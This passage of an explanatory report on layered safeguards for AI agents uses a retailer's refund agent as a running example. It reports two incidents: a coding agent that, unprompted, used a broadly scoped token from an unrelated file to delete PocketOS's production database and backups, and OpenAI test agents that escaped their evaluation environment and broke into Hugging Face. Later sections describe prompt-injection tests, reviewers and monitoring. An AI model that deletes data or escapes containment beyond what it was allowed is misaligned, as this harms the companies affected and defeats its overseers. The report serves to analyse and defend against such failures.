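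These conflicts have different solutions. The filter needs its own budget, which the agent cannot use. The retailer can delete the customer's words but keep the order number, amount and time of each refund for longer. The analyst needs a verified account for which the provider relaxes its refusals, and the retailer should arrange this before the first attack.

*Exceptions* leave a gap while a safeguard is turned off for testing, maintenance, an emergency or a busy season. Norman says the most dedicated workers create these exceptions, propping open locked doors with waste baskets because the doors keep them from doing their jobs. Punishing these workers doesn't remove the reason for the exception.

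A short exception can matter far more than its length suggests. Suppose the fraud filter misses 5% of frauds, and the retailer turns it off for the three busiest days of the year, when fraud runs at ten times the usual rate. Nearly 8% of the year's frauds then happen while the filter is off, which raises the miss rate for the whole year to about 12%. The retailer's policy gives exceptions an expiry date, but another safeguard, such as a lower refund limit, should cover the same risk until the filter is back on.

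A *voided assumption* arises when a change in one layer removes something another layer relied on. Suppose the payment service starts to accept batches of 50 refunds, and each batch counts as one action. The agent's limit of 30 actions a minute still works as designed, but two batches of $100 refunds now use up the daily cap of $10,000. This takes seconds instead of three minutes and twenty seconds, so the clerk has almost no time to exercise the right to stop the agent. The retailer can guard against this by recording what each layer assumes, such as "one action is one refund". When anything changes, staff can search the record and retest every layer that relied on the old behaviour.

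### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's main database with a single request that took nine seconds.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when three months of data seemed lost. Railway's Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after the company had recovered the data. Both had a reputation to protect, so the points on which they agree are the most reliable.

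They agree that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when a credential did not work. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it had authority over everything in the company's Railway account.

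| Layer | State on 24 April | Why it did not stop the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive actions | Two sets, from Cursor and PocketOS | The same model had to interpret and follow both |
| Separate staging environment | In place | The token also worked on the live system |
| Narrower tokens | Available, according to Railway | PocketOS's token had the widest access |
| Confirmation or a limit on deletions | None for direct requests, according to Crane | Nothing delayed the request |
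| 48-hour period to undo a deletion | In Railway's dashboard | Direct requests bypassed it |
| Backups of the volume | In place | The same deletion removed them or made them look unavailable |
| Off-site disaster backups | In place, according to Railway | PocketOS did not know it could rely on them |

Both sets of written rules depended on the same model obeying them, so it is unsurprising that, as Crane writes, both failed at once. One of the rules the agent later quoted was also narrower than it sounds, because it prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program for tracking changes to code, and the deletion did not use Git. The agent's written "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what happened.

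The token was a second shared dependency because it gave access to the test system, the live database and the backups. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab lists several types with narrower access, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

Railway and Crane may be talking about different restrictions. Railway's narrower tokens mainly limited where a token worked, such as one project or environment, while Crane also wanted to limit what it could do. PocketOS probably needed the token to manage web addresses for its live site, so a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

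Railway had designed its programming interface for scripts, assuming that the people who wrote them had already decided what should happen. That assumption no longer held once customers connected agents, which act on their own reading of a task, even though the interface itself had not changed. The dashboard, by contrast, made people confirm a deletion and let them cancel it for two days. Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the same two-day delay in the programming interface would have left ample time to cancel the deletion.

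The backups show what can happen when nobody is responsible for a duty. Crane believed that Railway's volume backups protected the company, but wiping a volume also deleted its backups, as Railway had documented. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane helped the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories and calendars.

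On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab confirms that the customer had all its data back but does not say which copy Railway used. Some layer evidently worked, but there would have been much less disruption if both companies had known beforehand what it covered and how long a recovery would take.

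Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests and to the deletion of backups, and promised to make it clearer what each token can access. The delay is the stronger fix, because it works even if the agent misunderstands its task, the customer picks the wrong token and nobody has read the documentation. But it only helps if someone notices the deletion within two days. The retailer should also keep a copy of its records that the agent's credentials cannot delete, and occasionally restore it to check that it works.

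### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills left their test environment and entered the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had several earlier warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

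| Date | Warning or decision | Who knew or acted |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet and communicate with one another without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the agents, but the evaluation continues | On-call staff |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an internal service to fail | A security team, which closes the routes it knows about |
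| By 8 July | Evaluations are running again, and agents regain access to the internet | Nobody recognises the renewed access |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face is at its height | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected | OpenAI, as a customer |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | The security team |
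| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible, and says so publicly | OpenAI's investigators, then the public |

Monitoring produced an alert two weeks before the intrusion reached its height, but on-call staff wrongly decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Their decision may have looked reasonable at the time, because agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to behave like hackers. The same staff may also have received many alerts that summer that came to nothing.

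The July decision was harder to get right because the leaders who handled the service failure did not know about the agents' communication or understand what it meant, although another team had seen it more than a month earlier. They treated the event as a security fault, and the evaluation resumed after the fault was repaired. If they had known about the May observation, they would have had reason to ask why the agents kept looking for ways out. OpenAI was still reviewing how this happened when it published its account.

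The retailer could have the same problem on a smaller scale. A clerk notices three odd refunds, an engineer sees the agent retrying a blocked payment, and neither tells the other. A single log of unexpected behaviour, which the two managers must read before they restart the agent, would bring these observations together.

The incident also shows how an exception can remove several layers at once. OpenAI protects its public products with instructions, automated reviewers and classifiers, but it did not apply these in the evaluation. It also monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in this evaluation. That left the test environment as the main barrier. OpenAI had tested it, but the agents used previously unknown flaws.

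There was a good reason for part of the exception. A company that wants to know the worst a model can do has to let it try, which justifies turning off the safeguards that block or discourage an attempt. The same reason does not apply to monitoring, which can alert a person to intervene without changing the model's behaviour. But monitoring uses computing power, so a team in a hurry may still be tempted to skip it.

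OpenAI has since estimated how much the missing layers would have helped. In a test it created after the incident, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

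The second estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the June alert suggests this was far from certain.

The changes OpenAI announced in August address both problems. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For models in the class of Sol's successor, Astra, this applies whenever they use tools. The company is also setting clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It is isolating test environments further, so that compromising one part is not enough to reach the internet.

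The most useful change is that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be enough under the new rule. However, the rule applies only if someone or something grades the alert as severe, and the June alert might not have qualified. The 30-minute limit is also short enough for an intrusion that develops over days, but too long for an incident like the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. OpenAI's stated goal is for software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

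Most of the evidence about the warnings comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis covers what the agents did at the height of the incident, but does not independently check the decisions that OpenAI's staff were responsible for in May and June.

### What the cases and the counts can show

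The PocketOS and OpenAI cases show that these gaps occur in practice, even in organisations with many safeguards or many experts. PocketOS had two sets of rules and two kinds of backup, and OpenAI employs specialists in this kind of risk. OpenAI's experience was not isolated, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models broke into real systems during testing.

The cases cannot show how common the gaps are or which remedy matters most. Several things went wrong in each, and avoiding just one of them might have prevented the harm. At PocketOS, either a token with fewer permissions or a delayed deletion could have been enough. Crane and Railway had an interest in emphasising different remedies.

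Larger collections of incidents do not fully solve this. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. That supports the view that ordinary mistakes deserve as much attention as attacks, but Cyera sells security software for AI, and the count cannot be turned into a rate without the number of agents in use. Finding 188 cases in 10,000 deployments would be alarming, but finding 188 in ten million would be reassuring, provided that most incidents had come to light.

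Many incidents have probably not become public. The PocketOS deletion became known because its founder was angry and wrote about it publicly. A company that lost a day's work and restored it from a backup would have no reason to tell anyone. The intrusion at Hugging Face affected a second company, which made it harder to keep private than an accident inside OpenAI. New reporting laws will also make comparisons over time misleading, because the number of known incidents will rise when companies have to report them, even if agents become safer.

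Entries can also be wrong or out of date. In the OECD's incident monitor, the AI-written summary of *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records the deletion of "all backups" and a significant loss of data. The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery, so anyone who used it to count permanent data losses would count one too many. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists the same event as number 1469, so adding the two collections together would count it twice.

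A more basic bias affects any attempt to judge layered safeguards from accidents, because accident records include only the cases in which every layer failed. If agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions and the layers stop 990, the accident database will contain ten cases. If the layers were useless, it would contain 1,000. Every layer would have failed in every recorded case either way, so reading the cases more closely would not show whether the layers worked. An investigator would need to know about the 990 stopped attempts, which companies rarely publish. A deployer can count its own, however. The retailer's payment service already logs every refund it rejects, and the clerks could record each fraud they stop along with the layers it had already passed.

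## Designing and testing the measures as one system

The retailer's fraud manager can test the fraud filter, and its privacy officer can test the address check, but neither test shows what all the safeguards together let through. To find that out, someone has to list the harms, work out which safeguards could prevent each one, and then attack the deployment from end to end. Engineers in older industries identify the harms with hazard analysis and bow-tie diagrams, and argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

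### Hazard analysis with STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, turns Leveson's view of accidents into a procedure for finding dangerous commands. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the *losses*, which are outcomes the people involved will not accept, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Each hazard, turned around, gives a constraint.
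2. Draw who controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back up.
3. Ask of each command how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, and how to prevent it.

The third stage uses a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder to skip the unfamiliar cases. Applied to two commands in the refund deployment, they give:

| How the command goes wrong | The agent's command to pay | A clerk's command to stop the agent |
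|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A valid claim goes unpaid | The agent keeps paying a fraudster |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The agent pays a false claim | Honest customers wait because of a false alarm |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before checking the courier's record | The agent has already reached its cap |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Not applicable to a single payment | A manager restarts the agent before anyone finds the cause |

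A security review might have missed the unpaid claim, because it does not look like an attack.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used the method to derive rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and email tools both work properly. Starting from the loss of privacy, they derived a requirement that notification emails contain only essential details, and then a rule that no email may contain data private from its recipient. To prevent the opposite failure, in which attendees are not told of a change, they added a rule that the agent must email every attendee after each change. Using a formal model of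 the system, they found leaks without the rules and none with them, within the limited number of steps explored. This checked the design rather than a working agent, and in practice the rules would need reliable labels for which data is private.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe command was a shutdown order that arrived too late. This could happen if staff saw the danger but had to wait for permission, or if the warning sat in a queue. The researchers used a second method, which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm. This analysis highlighted the team that sets the company's rules, because that team controls the agent's instructions, the sandbox, the code review and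 the alert thresholds. Under pressure to work faster, the team could loosen all of them by small, reasonable steps, until the same problem passed through every layer.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably have found a different set of hazards. They also relied on companies' descriptions of their work, which may differ from what staff do. The retailer can avoid the second problem by asking its clerks how they do their work.

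STPA takes time but can be worthwhile. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Language models can do some of the listing, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards, including a report being emailed before its errors are resolved. If the tool runs on the same model as the refund agent, it may also overlook the same things.

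### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram is quicker to make because it covers only one harmful event. The analyst puts the event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, then adds the barriers on each path. In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), the event is losing control of a dam's spillway gate. A malicious command is one of the causes, redundant sensors are a barrier before the event, and manual override is a barrier after it.

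For the refund agent, the event might be sending one customer's address to another. The causes include prompt injection and a mixed-up order number, and the barriers against them are the restricted order tool and the software check on outgoing addresses. The right-hand side is almost empty, because the retailer can warn the person affected but cannot undo the disclosure. This gap shows that the barriers on the left-hand side have to be very good.

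Bow-ties can also make a design look safer than it is. If the customer's login protects three paths, it appears on the diagram three times, although one stolen password defeats all three. Carlucci and colleagues rejected the method for their study because it traces harm to failed parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loosening of standards may not have.

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, had 35 developers of AI agents at IBM each draw a bow-tie diagram for a risk their team had tried to reduce. The interview took about an hour, so any retailer could use the method. The developers named many controls, such as human confirmation, time limits and checks by a second model. But 22 of the 35 described mitigation as adding engineering costs, and 15 said they had limited ownership of some risks, often because another team had built the component. The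 developers also lacked reliable ways to check whether their controls worked. Teams need to test each barrier to measure its miss rate, since the diagram only records that the barrier is in place.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. The writer starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, attaches evidence to each of these, and then looks for objections. The result for the refund agent might begin like this:

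- **Main claim:** in an ordinary week, fraud costs less than $2,000.
  - Fraudsters submit about 140 false claims a week, averaging $90. *Evidence: past investigations.*
  - The safeguards together miss at most 4% of them. *Evidence: 10 misses in 500 staged frauds.*
  - Staff would notice within a day if false claims rose sharply. *Evidence: a drill.*

On these figures, fraud would cost about $500 a week (140 × $90 × 4%). The argument would fail if fraudsters sent four times as many claims, even if every safeguard worked as well as before. It also doesn't cover a trick that succeeds every time and lets fraudsters take the whole $60,000 daily allowance. The retailer needs a separate argument for that case, based on the cap and how quickly clerks can stop the agent.

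*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a much longer draft case for a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The main claim has a target of 1 in 10,000 and covers three months. If 1 in 10,000 is the chance of serious harm in each three-month period, Butler and Finelli's objection applies, because confirming it would take about 30,000 harmless periods, or 7,500 years. The case therefore has to rest on argument as well as testing.

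Barrett and colleagues listed 18 objections to their own draft and left most of them unresolved. One of the most serious was that four properties of the system, claimed to be sufficient together, are sufficient only if they share no failure mode. Another was that an agent might act faster than its overseers can respond. They also found that the 1 in 10,000 target had no derivation. The company would rather know about these problems before the agent writes any code for a robot.

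The drafters had hoped to reuse a case by Google DeepMind, which argued that its models could not cause severe harm by scheming inside Google. It did not transfer well because it relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model, and because Barrett and colleagues took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion in damage. The drafters want providers to supply cases that customers can build on, stating how the model fails and what the customer must do. Until then, a retailer has to assume that "safe" in a provider's document means safe in the provider's own setting.

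Feakins and colleagues criticise many safety cases for advanced AI because developers write them just before release to justify a finished system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a document is written to approve what the company was going to do anyway. AI makes such documents easy to produce. The refund agent should therefore not help write its own safety case or have access to the test results.

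### The marginal value of a layer

The *marginal value* of a layer is the fall in risk when someone adds it to the layers already there:

M = R(existing layers) − R(existing layers + new layer)

Suppose fraudsters send the retailer 20 false claims a day, averaging $90, and the existing check misses 10% of them. The expected loss, R, is then $180 a day. Adding a check against the courier's record reduces the misses to 2% and the loss to $36, so its marginal value is $144 a day. A further filter that halved the remaining misses would save $18 a day. If it also wrongly held 1% of the day's 980 honest claims, releasing them would take about $20 of clerks' time, and the retailer would be better off without the filter.

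To measure these values, the retailer can work on a copy of the deployment with test accounts and no real money:

1. Run the 500 staged frauds with every layer on, and count those that end in a payment.
2. Turn off one layer, run the same claims again, and count again.
3. Restore that layer and repeat with the next.
4. Turn off together any layers that depend on the same thing.

Counting payments, and not alerts, makes this an end-to-end test. An alert that nobody acts on does not save any money.

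Step 4 matters because removing one layer at a time undervalues backups. If two identical filters catch the same frauds, removing either one changes nothing, so both might wrongly appear useless. Testing every combination would avoid this error, but nine layers have 512 combinations. Ten runs plus a few well-chosen pairs are a reasonable compromise.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that a defence's value depends on which others are already in place. Their automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a model's instructions. With all the defences on, none of 5,000 attacks obtained any protected text. Without a simple filter that blocks replies containing text from the instructions, 23 did. No attack succeeded with the filter alone either, so adding the other defences to it had no measurable benefit.

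Removing the other defences might still be a mistake. The worst of the 23 leaks scored 0.1, and each secret counts for 0.3, so none included a secret. When the attacker faced these defences one at a time, each eventually let nearly everything through. Together they would limit the damage if someone switched the filter off by accident. The filter also protects only text that someone has set it to look for. Deep and colleagues mostly work for a company that sells AI testing, which is a reason to want the results replicated.

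A layer can also protect the system's usefulness. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a defence that removes an attacker's instructions and continues with the user's task. In tests under direct attack, 85.56% of user tasks still succeeded with this defence, compared with none when the software blocked suspicious requests. A test that counted only successful attacks would not have shown this difference.

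### What "off" means

Turning a layer off requires deciding what happens to the cases it would have checked. If the retailer disables its fraud filter, the claims could go straight to payment, wait for a clerk or fail, and the filter's value depends on which of these the retailer chooses.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, used 25,000 prompts to measure how much one stage of their own group's four-stage defence affected its decisions. The stage is a model that judges borderline cases. Switching it off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what "off" meant. They then left the stage running but replaced its answer with a fixed one, such as "harmless" every time. This showed that its answers could affect at most 152 decisions, all on attacks. Other rules blocked nearly everything else the stage received, whatever it answered.

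That is why a much stronger classifier hardly improved the system when put in the same place, where nothing depended on its judgement. The retailer would have the same problem if it bought an excellent filter for claims above $100 but sent all of those claims to a clerk regardless of the filter's verdict. Of 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed, 16 were tested by removing or isolating parts, and none by using fixed answers. Many published figures for a layer's value may therefore partly reflect how its designers handled the leftover cases.

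### The same kind of reviewer on different models

How much a layer adds also depends on the model beneath it. In a July 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran two coding products with and without an automated reviewer. The test used 72 scenarios, each run 10 times, in which a web page or other outside content contained malicious instructions. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

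| Product | Attack success without the reviewer | With the reviewer | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 percentage points |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, running its latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% | 0.09 percentage points |

In Codex, 137 of 720 attacks succeeded without the reviewer and 42 with it, so the reviewer prevented about 69% of the successful attacks. In Claude Code, even a perfect reviewer could have reduced the success rate by only 0.09 percentage points, because almost all the attacks already failed without one. Claude Code without its reviewer also had a far lower attack success rate than Codex with one. For this kind of attack, a deployer with a vulnerable model might gain more by changing the model than by adding a reviewer.

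Each reviewer ran only on its own company's models, so the test does not show which reviewer is better. Comparing them would require running each reviewer on each model. The attacks were new to every model in the table, and Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, but Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older Claude model. The test also left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

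Zero successes in 720 runs would put the true rate below about 0.4% if the runs were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike, and if each scenario counts only once, the limit is about 4%. The small marginal value also applies only to prompt injection. Claude Code's reviewer blocks many actions that are meant to help but exceed the agent's authority, and an attack test does not count these.

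### Retesting on unseen attacks

Developers who know which test exposed a weakness may fix little more than the cases in that test. Apollo Research guarded against this when it tested the same Claude Code reviewer. It inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, gave Anthropic a set of those that had succeeded, and withheld another set. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the code and where it was going. Apollo then ran the attacks it had withheld.

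On that held-out set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had worked from. The update also introduced some new misses, about 2% of the attacks the reviewer had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If a reviewer starts with 12 misses in 100 attacks, halving them leaves 6, and missing 2% of the other 88 adds almost 2 more.

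The retailer can copy this arrangement cheaply. The fraud manager could give the engineers 300 of the 500 staged frauds and keep 200 for the retest. Staff would have to replace those 200 once the engineers had seen the results in detail. They should also retest honest claims, since a filter can catch more fraud just by flagging more claims overall.

### The refund agent's full table

The table below puts the retailer's main safeguards together, including several that it would have to add to its original limits.

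| Harm | Layer | Owner | What it depends on | What happens if it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or mistaken refunds | Limits of $100 a refund and $60,000 a day | Fraud manager | Payment service | Refunds stop and claims wait |
| | Fraud filter | Fraud manager | Rented model, order database | Claims wait for a clerk |
| | Check of the courier's record | Head of customer service | Courier's tracking system | Missing-parcel claims wait for a clerk |
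| | Clerk's approval above $100 | Head of customer service | Clerks' time, order database | Large claims wait |
| Small frauds spread over many accounts | Count of refunds per bank card and address | Fraud manager | Payment records | Fraud continues unnoticed |
| Leaked addresses | Order tool that opens only the claimant's orders | Privacy officer | Customer's login | Claims wait for a clerk |
| | Comparison of addresses in outgoing messages | Privacy officer | Customer's login | Messages wait for a clerk |
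| Wrongful refusals | "Ask a person" button | Head of customer service | Clerks' time | Customers give up |
| | Monthly comparison of refusal rates | Internal auditor | Decision log | Unfairness continues unnoticed |

The fourth column shows that both defences against leaked addresses rely on the login. Both will treat someone with a stolen password as the customer and let the address through. The agent could show only the last few characters of an address, even to its owner, which would protect most of it without relying on the password.

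The last column shows that two layers fail silently, so staff should send a staged case through each of them every week to check that it still responds. Most of the other layers fail cautiously, by making claims wait. That is sensible for each layer on its own, but nearly all those claims wait for the same few clerks.

If the fraud filter crashes one morning, the day's 1,000 claims go to five clerks. At four minutes per claim, the clerks can judge 600 in an eight-hour day, leaving 400 customers without an answer. The retailer has no layer for this harm. The monthly comparison counts only refusals, so it would miss claims that nobody has judged, and the "ask a person" button would add to the queue. STPA had already identified this kind of backlog as one way that valid claims could go unpaid.

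To fix it, the retailer first needs to make someone responsible for waiting times, and the head of customer service is the obvious choice. Software should alert that person when the queue exceeds what the clerks can finish by the promised time. During an outage, the payment service could also release payments for claims under $20 if the courier's record confirms the loss, up to a total of $2,000. At an average of $12, this would settle about 160 claims. The remaining 240 would take 16 hours, or a day's work for two people from another team, who would need to be trained beforehand.

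The new rule could cause harm, because a fraudster might crash the filter on purpose. The courier check would still apply, and the retailer could lose at most $2,000 in one outage. That loss is acceptable only if the filter does not crash every day, so repeated outages should suspend the rule.

### A few strong measures or many varied ones

There is a respectable argument that the table's nine layers are already too many. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have so many hidden interactions, and spread failures so quickly, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. Safety devices can make this worse by adding more interactions. Leveson does not share his fatalism, but she also prefers to remove a hazard through design before adding equipment to guard against it. Four layers form 6 pairs and nine form 36, and staff have to consider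 each pair when something changes.

Doshi and colleagues similarly favour narrow AI agents with fixed rules, even though these will do less, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Deep and colleagues' filter test also supports simplicity, since one plain rule did as well as the whole set.

The other side can point out that such rules exist only for harms someone can define exactly. No rule distinguishes an honest story about a lost parcel from an invented one. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a content filter reduced the success of simple attacks by 78% but of sophisticated ones by only 42%, while a final check of the model's responses stopped about 60% of the attacks that had passed two earlier defences. The last figure matters most for judging a backup because it covers only attacks the other defences missed.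 Combining different methods also forces an attacker to solve several problems at once.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that all five of these established industries combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else.

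A simple design is better when the harm is irreversible, a rule can define it, and every route to it passes through one point that the deployer controls. Examples include deleting a database and sending an oversized payment. Varied layers are better when the harm depends on judgement, attackers adapt, and the deployer can give each layer different information. They also require enough staff to maintain and retest them. An organisation with one engineer may be safer with three safeguards that the engineer understands than with nine that nobody has tested since installation.

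For the refund agent, this means fixed rules for payments and addresses, and a few different checks for fraud. The retailer could also remove a hazard altogether by stopping the agent from reading customers' full addresses. It would then need neither of the two layers that now protect them, and engineers would have less to maintain.

### Rollout, drills and changes

A staged rollout limits the damage from whatever the analysis missed. The retailer could begin by letting the agent recommend refunds while clerks make every decision, and then let it decide 5% of claims, about 50 a day. The daily cap should fall in proportion, from $60,000 to $3,000, because keeping the original cap would expose the retailer to the full loss while it knows least about the agent.

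Anthropic also introduced its automated reviewer in steps. In August 2026 the reviewer became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, while large organisations could review the change before adopting it. Early users bear more of the risk, so a company planning a rollout should also consider who would be harmed and whether they could recover.

Drills test the people and the connections between layers. Staff might stage a fraud at 3 a.m., without warning the clerk on duty, and time how long the agent keeps making false payments. They should time from the first false payment to the last, so that the result includes the time taken to notice the problem and find the right button. In a drill, staff should also switch off the order database, restore the records from a backup, and fill the clerks' queue to see whether the alert works.

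Some tests have to continue for as long as the system is in use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that keeps paying people to attack its safeguards after release. The developer estimates the risk a month ahead, because it may need that long to correct a problem, and acts before the estimate reaches its limit. The retailer could do the same over a shorter period. If a new fraud rule takes a week to write, staff should start on it when losses are heading for $2,000 a week, before they reach that level.

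The measures need retesting when the system changes, and a new model is the most disruptive change. In Barrett and colleagues' example, an agent running an updated model may not add code to the product until the company has checked it again. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a new model replaces an old one, behaviour changes overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old model. They also recommend tracking slower changes, such as how many exceptions are open, how old they are, and how long staff take to act on an alert.

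When a deployer changes a safeguard, logs of past tasks can show part of the effect. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays logged tasks under the new version of the safeguard. If the new version would have made the same decisions as the old one, the log already contains the outcome. If it would have stopped the task, the deployer can work out what the stop would have prevented. But if the agent may try again after a refusal, the log cannot show what it would have done next.

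In tests with a coding agent, a log of 7,200 tasks was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two rules that allowed retries. Zhao and colleagues reran only the tasks each rule would have interrupted, starting from copies of the system saved at the point of interruption. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with about half as many calls to the agent. The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent does not know about the new rule, and its predictions were wrong when the agent's instructions announced the rule.

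The log also has to record when the harm occurred. If it records only that a task ended badly, nobody can tell whether the new rule would have intervened before or after the damage. In these tests, that uncertainty raised the upper estimate of harm by as much as 2.5 times. The retailer should therefore decide what to record before the agent handles its first claim. For each refund, the log should include the evidence the agent had seen, each layer's decision, and the time the money was paid out.
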